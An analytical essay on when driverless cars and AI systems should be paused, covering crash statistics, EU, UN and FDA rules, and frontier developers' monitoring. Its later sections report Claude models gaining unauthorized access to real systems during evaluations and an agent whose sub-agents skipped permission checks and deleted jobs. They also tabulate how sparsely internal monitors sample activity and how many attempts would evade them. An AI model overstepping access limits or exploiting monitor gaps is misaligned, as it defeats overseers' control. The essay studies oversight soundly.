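The best-known argument for counting the harm caused by delay comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They used a model to compare allowing driverless cars onto the market when they were only 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Introducing the cars early could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. In the long term, waiting did not reduce road deaths under any of the conditions they explored.

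This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection from a new technology, but it bears much less on whether one company should pause one fleet to repair a fault. The taxis in the example prevent 20 injury crashes a year compared with human drivers, so a two-week pause would cause less than one extra injury crash. If engineers have found a fault that could plausibly do more harm than that in two weeks, the same concern for lives favors pausing.

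Others defend comparing automated driving with human driving. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government called for a *positive risk balance*, meaning that automated driving should cause no more harm than human driving. The public may want a wider margin. I-Connect007's *Self-driving Cars Must Reduce Traffic Fatalities by at least 75%* describes a survey-based study in which people would accept self-driving cars only if they were about four to five times as safe as human-driven cars.

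Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, accept a positive risk balance as one requirement but add others that a good average cannot offset. A company must not shift risk onto vulnerable people, and its cars must not drive in ways that would be negligent for a human driver. The company must also follow the industry's safety standards, meet regulators' requirements for particular risks, and address ethical concerns such as fairness.

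Suppose the taxis cause 20 injury crashes where human drivers would cause 40, but eight of the taxis' crashes injure pedestrians, compared with four of the human drivers'. A comparison of totals would allow this, but Koopman and Widen's rule on shifting risk would not.

The rule on negligence covers cases in which nobody is hurt. In 2025, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses but hit no one, so crash counts did not include the violations. A person who repeatedly did the same could lose their license even if they never hit a child.

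Supporters of the comparison reply that a few striking incidents can lead the public to reject a safer technology. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video". He is right that one video is little evidence of average safety, but it can reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares, and a regulator can respond to that fault without disputing the average.

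Koopman also makes a practical argument, telling Autonomous Vehicle International that Cruise, a rival of Waymo, had to shut down its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, although Cruise's data showed a much better record than human drivers'. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he calls net statistical safety "too abstract" and wants companies to deal with concentrations of risk. This also matters for Kalra and Groves' argument, because early deployment saves few lives if one bad crash ends it.

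The operator can resolve part of the disagreement by comparing the taxis with human drivers separately for each kind of driving. Suppose 5% of the taxis' miles are near schools, and four of their 20 crashes a year happen there, where human drivers would have two. A comparison of totals would show only that the service is twice as safe as human drivers, but keeping the taxis away from schools would prevent two more crashes a year.

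### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for average human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% rarer. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer, so the cars do not appear to be shifting risk onto pedestrians.

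An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, supports the general conclusion. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They had 35% fewer per mile in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

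This is good evidence that Waymo's cars make the streets where they operate safer overall. It does not settle whether Waymo may keep operating with a particular fault, for several reasons:

- **Roads.** Both comparisons leave out freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They therefore could not support the freeway service that Waymo suspended in November.
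- **Software versions.** Waymo combines all its driverless miles, so a fault that lasts three months barely changes the total. The company explains that smaller samples would make the results less certain.
- **Deaths.** Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even average drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over Waymo's distance.
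- **The benchmark.** Average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody has good figures for how far such drivers travel.
- **Empty cars.** A car with nobody in it has fewer people to injure. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82% rarer, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied.

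Before releasing new software, Waymo prepares a safety case in which it claims that its cars are safe enough. It does not use the comparison to make that claim, but uses the crash data afterwards to check whether the process worked.

A regulator would also struggle to apply the same standard to other companies. In the United States, companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo volunteers its mileage but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates. IIHS concludes that the federal data are not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

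### What the law requires

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains an explicit duty to stop. It concerns *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, and it divides the work between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it:

- The provider must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life.
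- If the provider has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.
- The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.
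- The provider must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The EU AI Act sets no minimum detection rate or maximum failure rate. It takes its definition of risk from EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if it could do more harm than is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose. A deployer could interpret those words as a fixed limit, a comparison or a balance of harms and benefits.

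The duty to suspend also depends on what the deployer knows. An employer whose hiring software wrongly rejects qualified applicants may never hear from them again, and so may never have a reason to stop. A deployer with a poor monitor will have fewer reasons to stop than one with a good monitor. The duty to monitor is meant to prevent this, but it requires only as much monitoring as the provider's instructions call for.

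These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for most listed uses, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On that timetable, the Act does not yet require an employer to suspend faulty hiring software.

The delay matters less for medical AI. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues point out in *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) that EU device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

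#### UN rules on automated driving

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents that the system causes, deal with any safety gaps they find, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. It doesn't specify what share of incidents the monitoring must detect, or how many incidents would require the cars to stop driving themselves. The authority can withdraw its approval if the vehicles no longer conform to the regulation.

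In January 2026, a working group approved a draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving. The draft combines in-service monitoring and reporting with a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. This links the evidence from operation more closely to the safety case it is meant to support.

#### The US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. They have 30 days to do so, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. The FDA can order a recall if there is a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm.

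To cover future updates, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and what result the new version must achieve. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including performance monitoring, is still a non-binding draft.

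The table compares the three sets of rules:

| Rules | Required detection rate | Time limit | When operation must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None | 2 to 15 days to report serious incidents | When the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk |
| UN Regulation 157 | None | None for reporting critical incidents | When the authority withdraws approval |
| FDA rules on devices | None | 5 working days or 30 days for manufacturers' incident reports | When the FDA orders a recall |

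All the time limits apply to reporting, and none restricts how long a system may run without a working monitor. Research offers limited help in setting such a limit for AI agents. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on validating agents, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time.

### Arguments from monitoring by AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI models publish their own arguments for continuing to use them, and Anthropic's are the most detailed. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible" and listed internal monitoring among its main safeguards, along with security controls and tests for dangerous goals. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from the same month also drew on experience with earlier models. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as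 very low but higher than for earlier models.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Misalignment* here roughly means a model acting in ways that a well-informed, reasonable person would clearly object to.

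For many kinds of catastrophe, the August report relies on a four-step argument about monitoring. A misaligned model would probably have to make many attempts, and many of these would happen where Anthropic monitors activity. The monitors would probably detect at least one attempt, and staff would then probably prevent the catastrophe.

This argument holds even when coverage is low, because a monitor that detects one attempt in ten will probably detect at least one of 50 attempts. But it holds only if the model makes many attempts and the early ones do little damage, so it cannot justify running a model that could cause a catastrophe in a single action.

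#### How much activity Anthropic monitors

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the share of internal activity that Anthropic's automated monitors read after the fact. The last column adds a calculation of how many separate attempts a model would have to make before the monitors had a 95% chance of reading at least one:

| Internal activity | Share read | Attempts needed |
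|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from common agent software | All | 1 |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | About 15,000 |

The calculation treats each attempt as a single item that the monitors may or may not read. A long attempt contains many items, so the monitors have more chances to notice it. If an agent makes 500 calls in the 0.2% category, there is a 63% chance that the monitors will read at least one. But they may read an item without recognizing a problem in it, so these percentages are upper limits on the detection rate.

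A second stage filters out likely false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers. They can review that many carefully, but the filter can also remove real problems. Anthropic acknowledges that the system does not cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

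METR's figure of 75% to 94% for OpenAI's traffic likewise describes what the monitors could receive, not what they would detect.

#### What the monitoring missed

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating happened in the category with 0.2% sampling. In three of its incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations because somebody had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found them only when it reviewed its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi considers this a serious objection to Anthropic's claim that it would notice if its models were badly misaligned.

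In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic was neither logging nor monitoring this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff discovered the agents. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but has no record to confirm this.

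The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. The setting that turned the classifiers off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. That is reassuring about the contractors, but Anthropic would have had no warning if one of them had been dangerous.

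These gaps weaken any argument that a system is safe because it has no recorded failures. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Millions of users may notice problems that Anthropic's own monitors miss, but few of them would see sabotage inside the company, which was the risk in question.

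Monitored use can also reveal what earlier tests missed. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing wider internal use, and the model's worst behavior appeared only later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

### What would make a developer stop

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for regular risk reports and for outside review of some of them. No finding in a risk report automatically blocks or withdraws a model, though the report can influence the company's decisions. One argument for this arrangement is that staff may write more honestly if a bad finding does not force a shutdown. The disadvantage is that people outside the company cannot tell in advance which findings would lead to a shutdown.

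The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* mainly tie safeguards to what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. These capability thresholds are useful before release, but less so for deciding whether to withdraw a model whose abilities have not changed and whose monitor has turned out to miss half of its failures.

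thezvi doubts that companies would follow even a clear threshold to the letter. He expects them to change a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and to act on an obvious danger that no threshold covers. He thinks they have made good decisions about releases so far, but would prefer them to keep commitments even when doing so seems unnecessary, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons for an exception.

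In practice, incidents have led developers to stop some activities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains what the company did after the summer's incidents. It paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. Before resuming its own evaluations, it took three measures:

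1. It built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
2. It searched the records of recent evaluations for earlier escapes and faulty settings.
3. It moved high-risk tests to more strongly isolated computers.

Outside testers had to adopt similar practices, including real-time monitoring. Some training environments stayed closed until staff could review them or Anthropic could improve the classifier. These conditions for restarting are sensible, and the new classifier can prevent harm, whereas reviewing sampled records afterward cannot. But Anthropic set the conditions after the failures, so we cannot tell from them what it would take to stop the next activity.

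Alarms also help only if people act on them. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Anthropic's August report considers both the total risk from its models and the risk they add given that other developers have similar ones. The added risk is relevant to whether one company's withdrawal would make the world safer. But unlike a comparison with human drivers, a stopping rule based on added risk can let every company continue while their combined risk is far above what any of them would accept alone. With five companies, each could pass the test because the other four would continue anyway.

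Regulators could break this deadlock by applying one limit to all of them. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says the European Commission has asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

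The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, and the Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules since August 2026. These rules require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. They also allow the Commission to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. They do not specify a detection rate for the developer's monitors. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers the tests in which the incidents happened. If they are right, the Commission may have power over a model on the market but not over the tests that revealed the danger.
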